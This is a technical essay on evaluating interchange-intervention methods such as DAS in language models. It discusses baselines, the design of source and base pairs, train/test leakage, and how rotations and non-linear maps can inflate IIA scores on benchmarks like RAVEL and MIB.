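Iso also assumes that one attribute can be changed in the network without changing the others. According to the high-level model, replacing Paris's country with Tokyo's should make the network place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. However, a country determines its continent, and a network could reasonably compute the continent from the country when prompted for it. The country subspace would then fail the isolation test even if the researcher had identified it correctly. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable and regard this as a finding about how the network organises knowledge.

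### What swapping the whole activation exposes

MIB includes the country, continent and language of cities from this dataset. Half of the base prompts ask for the attribute being moved, so the two kinds of pair are balanced. Half of the sources ask about a different attribute from the base, which helps to expose copying. If the base asks for Paris's continent and the source asks for Tokyo's language, a copied answer would be "Japanese", but the expected output is "Asia". The other half of the sources are Wikipedia sentences, which have no answer to copy. In the preprint, DAS generally did worse with the Wikipedia sentences when locating the country in Gemma.

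Swapping the entire activation (the full-vector baseline) is a good check on a set of pairs because it shows how much of the score can be achieved without separating one variable from another. The results below are for the best layer, in percent. The city rows come from the preprint and the others from the conference version. The last column is calculated from the pair designs.

| Variable | Gemma: DAS | Gemma: full vector | Llama: DAS | Llama: full vector | Swap with no effect |
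|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 93 | 77 | 91 | 68 | 33 |
| Letter of the right option | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Carry | 69 | 34 | 65 | 45 | 25 |
| Continent | 84 | 64 | 77 | 61 | at least 50 |
| Country | 67 | 57 | 61 | 53 | at least 50 |
| Language | 70 | 56 | 66 | 58 | at least 50 |

The full vector gets the letter right every time in both models. At the last token of the final layer this is bound to happen, because the network chooses its next token from that activation alone. A perfect score for DAS on the letter therefore does not show that it isolated anything. The averages over layers are more informative: 95 percent for DAS against 61 for the full vector in Gemma, and 94 against 77 in Llama. (For the letter, DAS could use half of the activation's dimensions, compared with 16 for the position and the carry.)

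Position is a better test, and the gap between DAS and the full vector is 16 points in Gemma and 23 in Llama. For the city attributes, the balanced design keeps the full vector's score close to 50 percent. Its scores on continent may be higher because there are so few continents that some cities share one. DAS scores 66 percent on language in Llama, only 8 points above swapping the full vector, which does not separate language from anything else.

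### Measuring the floor with a random rotation

It isn't always possible to calculate the score of a swap with no effect, especially when the network makes errors or the variable has an unusual distribution. Wu and colleagues estimated this score for Alpaca with the random rotation described earlier, which lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at one location in layer 10.

Swapping a small subspace chosen by a random rotation usually has almost no effect. A random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions contains, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of the difference between the source and base activations. For 16 dimensions out of 4,096, that is 0.4 percent. In Alpaca, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the representation in successful runs, but a random subspace of that size would still contain little of the difference.

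The floor was not the same for all four hypotheses. It was about 0.50 for the two that check the amount against the price limits and about 0.60 for the ones based on the midpoint or the whole price range. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the intervention should flip the answer. We can use this to estimate the pair mix. In a two-answer task with accuracy $t$, a swap with no effect also matches an output-changing pair whenever the network gets the base wrong, so its score is

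$$(1-p)\,t + p\,(1-t)$$

With $t = 0.85$, a floor of 0.50 corresponds to $p = 0.50$, and a floor of 0.60 to $p \approx 0.36$. The two hypotheses that did worse therefore had an easier set of pairs.

A random rotation baseline transfers very little from the source to the base, so it does not detect copying. Swapping the full vector transfers everything in the activation. A learned subspace should score higher than both baselines, except where the variable is the final answer or the activation holds nothing else that affects the output.

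### Random pairs or targeted pairs

The strongest reason to draw pairs at random is that the score is then an unbiased estimate of the all-pairs IIA in the original definition, which is fixed in advance. The researcher cannot choose pairs that favour the hypothesis, even by accident. Random pairs also vary everything at once, so swapping the value of a subspace that carries other information along with the variable will usually produce a wrong output.

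Random sampling can produce very few pairs on which the variable changes the output. If it does so on only 2 percent of random pairs, a sample of 1,000 contains about 20 informative ones, and a swap with no effect still scores 98 percent. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can underrepresent crucial settings or omit them. Targeted pairs focus the test on cases where the hypothesis could easily turn out to be wrong. In the multiple-choice task, for example, changing both the position and the letters guarantees that the two candidate variables predict different outputs.

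One weakness of targeted pairs is that their difficulty depends entirely on their design, as the 17+75 example illustrates. A pair that changes the right variable may still let several wrong explanations succeed. The resulting score is also weak evidence about typical inputs. A researcher who knows $a$ and $b$ from random pairs can easily recalculate IIA for any value of $p$. Targeted pairs don't allow this, because output-changing pairs built to a special pattern are not a representative sample of all output-changing pairs.

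It seems best to use both kinds, report them separately, and give $a$ and $b$ for the random set. Averaging the two, as in MIB's addition results, loses the information that made both worth collecting.

When comparing methods, using the same pairs for every method matters more than which pairs are used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition based on the MIB benchmark, explains that MIB fixes the source for each base. One team improved on earlier results for locating variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. If each team had drawn its own pairs, the gain could have come from an easier mix of pairs.

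### Finding the inputs on which swaps work

An intermediate score may mean that a hypothesis is roughly right everywhere or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for telling these apart. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.

2. Find a candidate location for the variable, using DAS or another method.

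3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point. Connect two inputs if the swap gives the expected output in both directions, with each serving once as the base and once as the source. Then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the possible connections are present. This group is the target bucket.

4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to, and examine what distinguishes the buckets.

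Finding the largest fully connected group in a graph is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs, adds one input at a time, and keeps the largest group it finds. The classifier guards against buckets that exist only because the search selected successes that occurred by chance.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to evaluate the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each part is a comparison between two tokens. They deliberately included only the final answer in the high-level model. At one location, DAS gave this variable an IIA of about 0.78. The method split the inputs into two buckets, according to whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true, and swaps worked well within each bucket but poorly between them.

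The explanation is that the subspace held $o_3$ and not the final answer. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, the final answer equals $o_3$, so the two can't be told apart in those cases. The score fits this explanation. If each of the three parts is independently true half the time, a swap that moves only $o_3$ would match the prediction for the final answer on 13/16 (81 percent) of random pairs. Li and colleagues then added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the high-level model as a variable and repeated the procedure, eventually recovering the whole formula.

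The mix of pairs matters here as well. In the bucket where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true, the answer is always "true", so every pair is output-preserving and a swap with no effect would score 100 percent. High accuracy is informative only in the other bucket, where the answer varies with $o_3$.

The method works best on the second task, in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs were connected in the graph. The target bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for those in the middle. A simple classifier based on position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90 percent, and 81 percent of the pairs among them were connected,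 which is the rate expected if each direction succeeds independently 90 percent of the time. A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder raised these figures to 98 and 97 percent. The simple classifier's 90 percent is a meaningful score because its bucket contains four different positions, so many of its pairs should change the output.

Results were less encouraging on the third task, where Li and colleagues looked for the language attribute of cities in Llama-3.1-8B. They used multi-task DAS, a version that Huang and colleagues designed to change one attribute while preserving the others. Held-out IIA was only 14.3 percent overall, but around 98 percent within buckets made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities in a pair are English-speaking, the expected output is the model's ordinary one, so a swap with no effect would score just as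 well. A bucket's IIA therefore can't be interpreted without that bucket's own value of $p$. Li and colleagues draw a similarly negative conclusion, that the subspace separates a few large language groups but does not represent language in general.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

Better pairs can rule out hypotheses that make different predictions, but more than one hypothesis may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many combinations of simpler steps compute XOR. One combination checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another checks separately for each of the two cases in which only one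 input is true.

Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms. For each one, they searched over groups of neurons and ways of reading a true-or-false value from their activations. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1. After excluding redundant versions of the same mapping, they still found a total of 159 ways to map the two algorithms onto the network with a perfect score. The score therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where its steps were located.

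In a repeat of the search on many networks trained on simple logic gates, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

Part of the problem is probably that XOR has so few cases on which a hypothesis could fail. Apart from small amounts of noise, it has only four inputs and therefore sixteen pairs, each with two possible outputs. Two-digit addition has about 66 million pairs and many possible answers, so a false hypothesis is much less likely to pass on every pair. One of the experiments is consistent with this explanation. When a network had to compute several gates at once, the number of perfect mappings fell as the number of gates increased to four, with no significant change beyond that.

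Nobody has done an exhaustive search of this kind on a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to one. They reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why. Wu and colleagues similarly conceded in 2023 that an IIA of 100 percent with their own method would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. Any mapping that works on the relevant inputs is enough to predict or control the network's answers, but claiming that the network adds by carrying requires evidence against the other algorithms that would fit.

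## Splitting the pairs into training, validation and test sets

Even a well-designed set of pairs makes a poor test if the researcher trained the rotation on the same inputs. Shuffling a long list of pairs and setting some aside for testing rarely prevents this, because the same inputs turn up in both parts of the list.

### Why shuffling the pairs leaks

Suppose a task has $N$ inputs and the researcher draws $M$ training pairs at random. Each pair has a base and a source, so there are $2M$ draws, and each draw misses a given input with probability $1 - 1/N$. The share of inputs that never occur in training is therefore

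$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{2M} \approx e^{-2M/N}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 training pairs, this is 13.5 percent. Both inputs of a test pair are new with probability 0.135², or about 1.8 percent. If the researcher generated 1,250 pairs and set aside 250 of them, the test set would look roughly like this:

| Inputs that also occur in training | Share of test pairs | Number out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
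| Both | 74.8% | 187 |
| One | 23.4% | 58 |
| Neither | 1.8% | 5 |

With 5,000 training pairs, the expected number of inputs missing from training is 0.05 out of 1,000, so almost every test pair consists of two inputs that also appear in training. Searching for repeated pairs would not reveal the problem, because 1,000 inputs can form a million pairs and a test pair has only a 0.1 percent chance of matching one of 1,000 training pairs.

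Reusing training inputs in new pairs matters because the network is frozen, so a given input always produces the same activation at a given layer and position. If the rotation has fitted a coincidence among the training inputs, that coincidence still raises accuracy on the new pairs, though it would not on pairs of new inputs.

In DAS, only the rotation is trained, so leakage can come only from the pairs used to train it. The network's familiarity with an input from pretraining doesn't count as leakage. Paris, for example, appeared many times in Llama's pretraining data, and the researcher wants to know how Llama represents it. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people, places and other entities from indirect descriptions, follows the same reasoning. It keeps the test entities out of the fine-tuning data but allows prompted models that may know them from pretraining.

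Leakage between training and test sets inflates some scores much more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors of hallucinated answers on questions about scientists, with several questions about the same person. It compares two ways of splitting the questions, and the score is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. A small neural network trained on Llama's internal representations scored 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when all questions about a person were kept together. Another detection method scored 0.917 and 0.908. The random split also used a single test set instead of cross-validation, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. These detectors are classifiers, but a rotation trained on a few hundred cities could also learn the cities instead of the attribute.

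### Splitting the inputs first

The remedy is to divide the inputs before making any pairs:

1. List the inputs and group those that are nearly the same, such as one addition problem in several wordings.

2. Assign each group to training, validation or test.

3. Draw the base and the source of each pair from the same part.

4. Check that the share of output-changing pairs is similar in each part. Otherwise a difference between training and test scores may only reflect the mix.

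5. Drop the pairs that would combine inputs from different parts, or report them separately.

An 80/20 split of 1,000 inputs gives 800 training inputs and 200 test inputs. These make 800² = 640,000 possible training pairs and 200² = 40,000 possible test pairs. The remaining 320,000 pairs are mixed, meaning they combine inputs from different sets. With a 60/20/20 split, 56 percent of all possible pairs are mixed. Dropping them does little harm in practice, because researchers rarely use more than a small fraction of the possible pairs.

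Pairs that combine a familiar input with a new one can help diagnose a failure. When only the source is new, the rotation has to read the variable from an unfamiliar activation. When only the base is new, it has to insert a familiar value into an unfamiliar activation. If IIA falls only in the first case, the subspace probably doesn't capture the variable in new inputs.

The 40,000 test pairs contain much less information than 40,000 independent pairs would, because they all come from 200 inputs. If the network represents one input oddly, that affects 399 pairs. Resampling the 200 inputs with replacement, rebuilding the pairs from each sample and recalculating IIA gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

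Scoring only the test pairs with two new inputs may not rescue a shuffled split, because there may be very few of them, as in the table above, and they may be unusual. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a study of software that sorts purchases into categories, illustrates the second problem. Under a random split, one model was right on 54.0 percent of test items whose text also occurred in training and 29.6 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 43.8 percent. When the researchers grouped identical items before splitting, accuracy was 40.4 percent. The leak had therefore added about 3 points, far less than the 24-point gap between familiar and new items would suggest. This is probably because common items almost always end up on both sides of a random split, so the new ones are mostly rare and difficult. The same could happen with pairs if some cities occur much more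 often than others.

### What each set is for

The training set is for fitting the rotation. The validation set is for every choice the researcher makes by comparing scores: the layer, the token position, the subspace size $k$, the learning rate, when to stop training and which random starting point to keep. The test set is for reporting the result once, after all these choices.

The validation set should differ from the training set in the same way that the test set does. A common mistake is to separate only the test set carefully. Suppose the test cities are new but the validation cities also occur in training. A larger subspace can fit more accidental features of the training cities and still do well in validation, so the researcher will tend to choose a $k$ that is too large for new cities.

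A researcher who compares layers on the test set and reports the best one is using the test set as a validation set, even if no input occurs in both the training and test sets.

### Levels of separation

Two inputs can differ and still have nearly everything in common. How far to separate them depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| What is new in the test set | Example | What leak remains |
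|---|---|---|
| Pairs of seen inputs | 17+25 with 30+47, after training on both in other pairs | Everything about each input |
| Inputs | A prompt about the continent of Paris, after training on one about its language | The same entity in another prompt, or the same number in another sum |
| Entities | New cities in the same templates | The wording, and many attribute values, since a new city may lie in a country seen in training |
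| Templates | New wording for the training cities | Every city and all its attributes |
| Variable values | Cities in countries absent from training | The wording, and related facts such as the continent |
| Entities and templates together | New cities in new wording | The attribute values, and often the answer format |

Testing on new cities shows whether the subspace works beyond the cities it was trained on, and testing on new templates shows whether it depends on the wording. Good results on one do not imply good results on the other, so these levels do not form a single scale from easy to hard.

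Holding out templates can be a weak test of whether the rotation works on new wording. Llama and similar models process text from left to right, so the activation at a token depends only on that token and those before it. The prompts "Paris is in the continent of" and "Paris is a large city" therefore produce identical activations at the word "Paris". If the swap takes place there, a new template that begins with the city gives the rotation the same activations as in training, and only the later processing is new. Testing the rotation on new wording requires templates that differ before the swap position, or a swap at a later position, after the templates diverge.

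A researcher can hold out values of a variable only if it has enough of them. The carry has two, and a researcher can't train a rotation to move it using only inputs with a carry of 0. The researcher can instead hold out the part of the input that determines the value, which for the carry is the two ones digits. The 8,100 addition problems contain only 100 combinations of ones digits, each occurring in 81 problems. After a random split of the problems, every combination in the test set will also have occurred in training, so a rotation could pass the test by fitting those 100 combinations one by one. Reserving 20 of the combinations for testing would rule this out.

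*KinyaMed* (2026), a paper about building a text corpus, reports that one of the corpus's two test splits held out whole families of examples but not the phrases that determined their labels. No test text was an exact copy of a training text, but all 114,321 test examples contained one of these phrases that also occurred in training, so the split was worthless as a test of generalisation. Nobody had read the overlap figure, although it had been in the project's records from the beginning.

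### RAVEL's held-out entities and templates

RAVEL, the dataset of cities, Nobel laureates and other entities, comes with two splits. In the Entity setting, Huang and colleagues divide the entities at random into 50 percent for training, 25 percent for validation and 25 percent for testing, and use the same templates in all three sets. In the Context setting, they divide the templates in the same proportions and use the same entities in each set. For Llama2-7B, the test set has between 4,000 and 15,000 pairs per entity type in the Entity setting and between 6,000 and 33,000 in the Context setting.

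The table below gives the results in percent, averaged over the five entity types. The Disentangle scores are the published ones, and the Cause and Iso averages come from the breakdown in the paper's appendix. (Cause is the score for changing the intended attribute, and Iso the one for leaving the others alone.)

| Method | What is new | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Entities | 48 | 65 | 56.5 |
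| DAS | Templates | 64 | 51 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Entities | 32 | 88 | 60.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | Templates | 48 | 83 | 65.6 |

Plain DAS gets about the same Disentangle score on new entities as on new templates. For both methods, however, Cause is 16 points lower on new entities than on new templates, as we would expect if the rotations partly learned the entities in the training set. For plain DAS, a higher Iso on new entities offsets almost all of this drop, because a swap with little effect also leaves the other attributes unchanged.

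The country of birth of Nobel laureates is an extreme case. With DAS, Cause is 72.8 percent for familiar laureates in new templates but only 25.3 percent for new laureates. Part of this difference may come from the subspace size, which Huang and colleagues chose separately using the validation set. The combined Disentangle scores are much closer, at 55.0 and 53.1, so a reader who saw only those would miss the main finding, that the rotation mostly fails to transfer the country of laureates it was not trained on.

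Huang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from an activation. On entities seen in training, accuracy was 99 or 100 percent for every attribute. On new entities, it was 96 percent for a city's continent, 78 percent for its country, 18 percent for its latitude and 1 percent for a laureate's year of birth. A probe can memorise the latitude of each training city, so near-perfect accuracy on those cities is weak evidence that the activation encodes latitude in any general way.

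Memorisation does not explain all of the drop. Accuracy was 0 percent for the past tense of new verbs because each verb has its own past tense, and a classifier cannot choose an answer absent from its training data. DAS does not have this limitation because it copies part of the source's activation. Its Cause score for the past tense of new verbs was 92.0 percent, although its Iso score was only 11.9 percent, so the swap also moved most of the verb's other properties. Holding out variable values is therefore a reasonable test for DAS, even where a probe could not pass it.

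Neither of RAVEL's two settings tests new cities in new templates, and neither holds out countries. The full dataset has 3,552 cities in 158 countries, or about 22 per country, so most test cities will share a country with a training city. Some templates begin with the city's name, and Huang and colleagues swap activations at the last token of that name. The text after the name can't affect those activations, so the Context setting reuses some training activations exactly.

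The paper is also inconsistent about how Huang and colleagues obtained the final scores. In the main text, they evaluated every layer and reported the highest test score, but in an appendix, they chose the settings on the validation set and ran the test once. If the main text is right, the scores above are slightly too high, though probably in both settings.

### MIB's public and private sets

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues provide four sets for each task: a training set for finding the variable, a validation set for tuning the method, a public test set for checking progress quickly, and a private test set for the leaderboard. To get a score on the private set, researchers upload their trained rotation and the location of the swap. The private set is a sensible addition because repeated use gradually turns a public test set into a second validation set.

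These are the sizes in the 2025 preprint:

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 4,920 | 4,920 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 2,484 | 2,484 |
| Four-option colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Easy science questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |

For their competition, Arad and colleagues reduced the public and private test sets for indirect objects and arithmetic to 1,000 examples each. They list 100,000 training, 16,000 validation and 1,000 test examples for the city attributes from RAVEL.

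The indirect-object task has the most thorough separation. A typical prompt is "After Ann and Tom met at the park, Tom handed a book to", and the correct continuation is "Ann". According to the main text of the preprint, the private set contains names and objects that are absent from the public training and test sets. An appendix describes a stricter design, in which Mueller and colleagues divided the templates, names, objects and places into four separate groups, one for each set, so that every test uses new entities in new templates. There are only 43 templates and 166 first names in total. If the groups are of equal size, each set of 10,000 prompts comes from about 11 templates and 42 names.

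The preprint gives no comparable rule for arithmetic. Each addition problem can occur in six wordings, and about 70 percent of the examples are in the training set. If Mueller and colleagues shuffled individual examples, about 99.8 percent of the test examples would repeat a training problem in different words (the chance that at least one of the other five wordings is in training is $1 - 0.3^5$). If they kept all the wordings of each problem in the same set, no test example would repeat a training problem. The negative result for the carry stands either way, because a leak would raise IIA and DAS still did poorly.

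A different weakness of the colour questions is their small number. In the pairs for the position and letter variables, the source is the base question with its options reordered or relabelled, so splitting by question keeps both inputs of each pair in the same set. But with three kinds of alteration, 50 test questions give at most 150 pairs. At an IIA of 93 percent, the standard error is about 2 points if all 150 pairs are independent and nearly 4 points if the three pairs from each question always succeed or fail together.

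Between the preprint and Arad and colleagues' report, the best-layer IIA of DAS for the position variable changed by two to four points, from 96 to 93 percent in Gemma, from 93 to 91 in Llama and from 96 to 100 in Qwen. Differences of this size are too small to rank methods by. But the competition entry with a simple non-linear projection raised the best-layer score for a city's country in Llama from 64 to 79 percent. With 1,000 test examples, sampling error is very unlikely to explain a 15-point gain.

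### Training scores in the original DAS paper

Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 pairs of inputs to train each rotation for their object-matching task and another 19,200 to test it. They captioned both main results tables as IIA on training data and reported the best of three runs in each.

This probably makes little difference for the matching task. One of the perfect scores comes from a layer with 16 neurons, where a rotation has at most 120 free parameters. A rotation with so few parameters has very little capacity to overfit 640,000 training pairs.

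The second experiment is more of a concern. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. For example, "A man is in a taxi" implies "A man is in a car". Their high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a perfect alignment that gave each variable 256 of the 768 dimensions. Choosing two such subspaces involves about 197,000 free parameters, and there were only 24,000 training pairs, so a score on the 1,920 test pairs would be much better evidence.

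The test would be even better if it used words that were absent from the rotation's training pairs. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the subspace for entailment and found that it consisted almost entirely of the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98 percent. If the network represents word identity in a general way, the subspace should also work for new words, but the rotation may instead have found directions that work only for the words in its training pairs. Held-out pairs built from those same words can't distinguish these possibilities.

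### A short leakage audit

The following checks can be run on any set of pairs before training, except for the last one, which needs the results.

1. For each input, record the entity or numbers, the template, the value of the variable and the text up to the position of the swap.

2. Compare these records between the training, validation and test sets. The creators of *IRC-Bench* did this for entities by intersecting their three lists, and every overlap was zero. For pairs, count how many test pairs have a familiar base, a familiar source or both.

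3. Find the smallest part of the input that determines the variable, such as the ones digits for the carry or the country for the continent, and check whether it occurs on both sides.

4. Look for near-duplicates. *Refnd* (2026), a paper on splitting datasets of related items, measures how similar each test item is to its closest training item. For short protein sequences, a random split left many test items with a training neighbour that was almost or completely identical. With DAS, the same check can be done on the activations at the position of the swap. An exact match there means the rotation has already met that activation, even if the prompts differ.

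5. After testing, report IIA separately for familiar and new inputs, entities and templates, wherever the test set contains both. Keep output-changing and output-preserving pairs apart here too.

The table shows the results the first four checks would give for two-digit addition in a single wording, with 80 percent of the problems in training. The middle column is for a random split of the problems. The last column is for a split by ones digits, which keeps both orders of each digit pair in the same set and still has every digit appear in training.

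| What a test problem shares with some training problem | Random split | Split by ones digits |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers, in the same order | 0% | 0% |
| Both numbers, in reverse order | 79% | 0% |
| Both ones digits | 100% | 0% |
| The first number | 100% | 100% |
| The value of the carry | 100% | 100% |

Both splits would pass a check for exact duplicates, but only the second tests whether the rotation can move the carry for combinations of digits that were not in its training data. The individual numbers still appear in training, and removing that overlap would require holding out whole numbers. With 72 of the 90 numbers in training and 18 in the test set, there would be 5,184 training problems and 324 test problems. The other 2,592 problems would contain one number from each group and would be discarded.

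## How fitting and selection inflate the score

IIA can rise for reasons unrelated to any variable in the network. Training may fit the rotation to chance features of the training pairs. If a researcher tries many rotations and reports the best one, its score may also be high partly by chance. Held-out pairs are the usual protection, but they detect some kinds of fitting much better than others, and they no longer protect against inflated scores once the researcher has used them to choose a rotation.

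### How much a rotation can fit

An activation in Alpaca has 4,096 entries, so a full rotation matrix has 4,096², or about 16.8 million. Wu and colleagues give this as the number of parameters, but only about 8.4 million are free, because the columns of an orthogonal matrix must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. Many of these only rotate the swapped dimensions among themselves, or the unswapped ones, which doesn't affect the swap. The swap still depends on only $k(d-k)$ free parameters. This number is largest, at about 4.2 million, when the subspace takes up half of the activation.

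Even a single direction can fit random labels. Suppose the training pairs contain 2,000 different addition problems, and we label each one "carry" or "no carry" by flipping a coin. Finding a direction $u$ that separates the two labels means solving 2,000 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless the activations happen to be linearly dependent, a solution exists and separates the labels perfectly.

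The swap must also change the output. Let $v$ be a second direction, at right angles to $u$, that strongly affects the output but along which the inputs hardly differ. Swapping $u$ alone does nothing if the later layers ignore it. Swapping $v$ alone does nothing because the base and source agree on it. But take the direction halfway between them, $q = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, with $u$ and $v$ of length 1. If the source and base differ by $\Delta$ along $u$, the swap adds

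$$q\,q^{\top}(h_s - h_b) = \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\,(u+v)$$

The base activation moves by $\Delta/2$ along $v$, so the output now depends on a value that the network itself never used. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trace this problem to Makelov and colleagues, who called it an "interpretability illusion". (They also note a reply that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method.)

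If $u$ separates the training problems only by accident, as with the coin flips, the swap will fail on held-out problems. But if $u$ encodes the carry and the network doesn't use it, the swap will work on held-out problems too.

### DAS on untrained networks

A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm for the task, so running DAS on one shows how much of a score the search can produce by itself. In the original DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues ran this test on the object-matching task, with untrained networks that were right half the time. The input had 16 dimensions, and they varied the size of the hidden layer. DAS could raise IIA only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

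Geiger and colleagues took this as evidence that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That seems fair for the small networks, but the results for the large ones suggest otherwise. A wide random layer computes many random functions of its input, and some combination of them may approximate the variable. It is hard to say whether a language model is wide enough for this to happen. An activation with 4,096 dimensions is very large for one yes-or-no variable, but a prompt is also a much richer input than four small objects.

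In 2023, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which has the same architecture as Alpaca. This network scored close to 0 percent on the price task. After training, the rotations reached an IIA of between 0 and 69 percent, depending on the token position. Always giving the most frequent answer would score 66 percent. The rotations near that level had learned little more than to push the output towards "Yes" or "No", without distinguishing between the two cases. DAS could also push the output towards "dog" and "give".

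The right baseline for the 69 percent is a constant answer. A swap with no effect would score about 0 percent, because the untrained network almost never answers "Yes" or "No", and comparing against that would make 69 percent look much more impressive than it is. The weaker Alpaca hypotheses, based on the midpoint and the whole price range, peaked only slightly higher, at 70 and 72 percent.

IIA on the random network then fell to 0 percent on all of Wu and colleagues' robustness checks, which alter the prompt or the answer words, and also when they applied the rotation to a second LLaMA-7B with different random weights. The second result is less informative than it sounds, because a rotation is fitted to one set of weights, and even a genuine subspace would probably lie elsewhere in a separately trained network.

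### Non-linear maps can fit almost anything

Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation with any invertible function $\varphi$:

$$h^{*} = \varphi^{-1}\big(P_{\text{rest}}\,\varphi(h_b) + P_k\,\varphi(h_s)\big)$$

DAS is the special case $\varphi(h) = Rh$. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some $\varphi$ provably gives a perfect match on every interchange intervention. The proof also requires the possible inputs to be countable, as text prompts are. Each input must produce a distinct activation in every layer, every answer must be reachable from every layer, and the network must be large enough to lay out the algorithm's variables in order.

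The construction is essentially a lookup table that stores the algorithm, so the network only has to produce the outputs. The function $\varphi$ gives each activation new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the input. Swapping coordinates between two different inputs then produces a combination that no single input produces. Since $\varphi^{-1}$ is unconstrained on such combinations, it can map each one to any activation from which the later layers give the expected output.

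This also explains how a non-linear map can succeed on a network that fails the task. If the base and source are the same input, $\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1}$ cancel, and the network gives its ordinary, possibly wrong answer. This constraint doesn't apply to other pairs, which make up nearly all of a typical test set, so the network's task accuracy places almost no limit on the score.

A proof that such a map exists does not guarantee that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested both, using a reversible neural network as $\varphi$. They worked mainly on the object-matching task from the original DAS paper. For language models they used the indirect-object task, where the model must name the person who receives something. The high-level model for this task has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They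 trained each map with two passes over a million interventions, swapping half the dimensions in the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

On held-out sentences, the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent in randomly initialised models of every size. The linear maps, by contrast, approached 100 percent in the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of the model's training. Their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy, which began to rise around step 3,000.

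### Training and held-out scores compared

The 100 percent on random models is a held-out score, so a held-out set alone was no protection. However, only the sentences were new. The names in them could also occur in training. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with separate names for training and testing, the result for the random network disappeared. The matching task gives a useful contrast:

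| What was new in the test | Map | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | Non-linear | 100% | Near 100% |
| Sentences and names | Non-linear | No alignment found | 100% |
| Sentences and names | Linear | No alignment found | Fairly high |
| All objects (matching task) | Non-linear | Over 80% | Near 100% |

With new names, the test distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not. The map for the random network had presumably learned to recognise particular names and their order, which doesn't help with names it wasn't trained on.

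The last row is more troubling because memorising the training objects cannot explain it. The objects in the matching task are vectors of random numbers, so practically every test input is new in every respect. A swap with no effect would score about 50 percent, yet the best of five runs with the most complex map scored over 80 percent on untrained networks. Most likely, the map learned to compare the objects itself, using an untrained layer that still carried nearly all the information about them. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that does the computation the researcher attributes to the network.

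A map can score highly on its training pairs and still do poorly on held-out ones. For the matching task, Sutter and colleagues also tested a high-level model whose only variable is the first object itself. On held-out pairs, IIA stayed around 50 percent with every kind of map. On its training pairs, the non-linear map reached at most 55 percent when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99 percent when there were 1,000. The network, the hypothesis and the type of map were the same, so the extra 44 points came from having fewer pairs to fit.

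### Non-linear methods in the 2025 shared task

These results are directly relevant to the competition that Arad and colleagues organised around the MIB benchmark. One team entered two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the rotated features through tanh, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network that mixes the features. The table gives test results in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

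| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the right option | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

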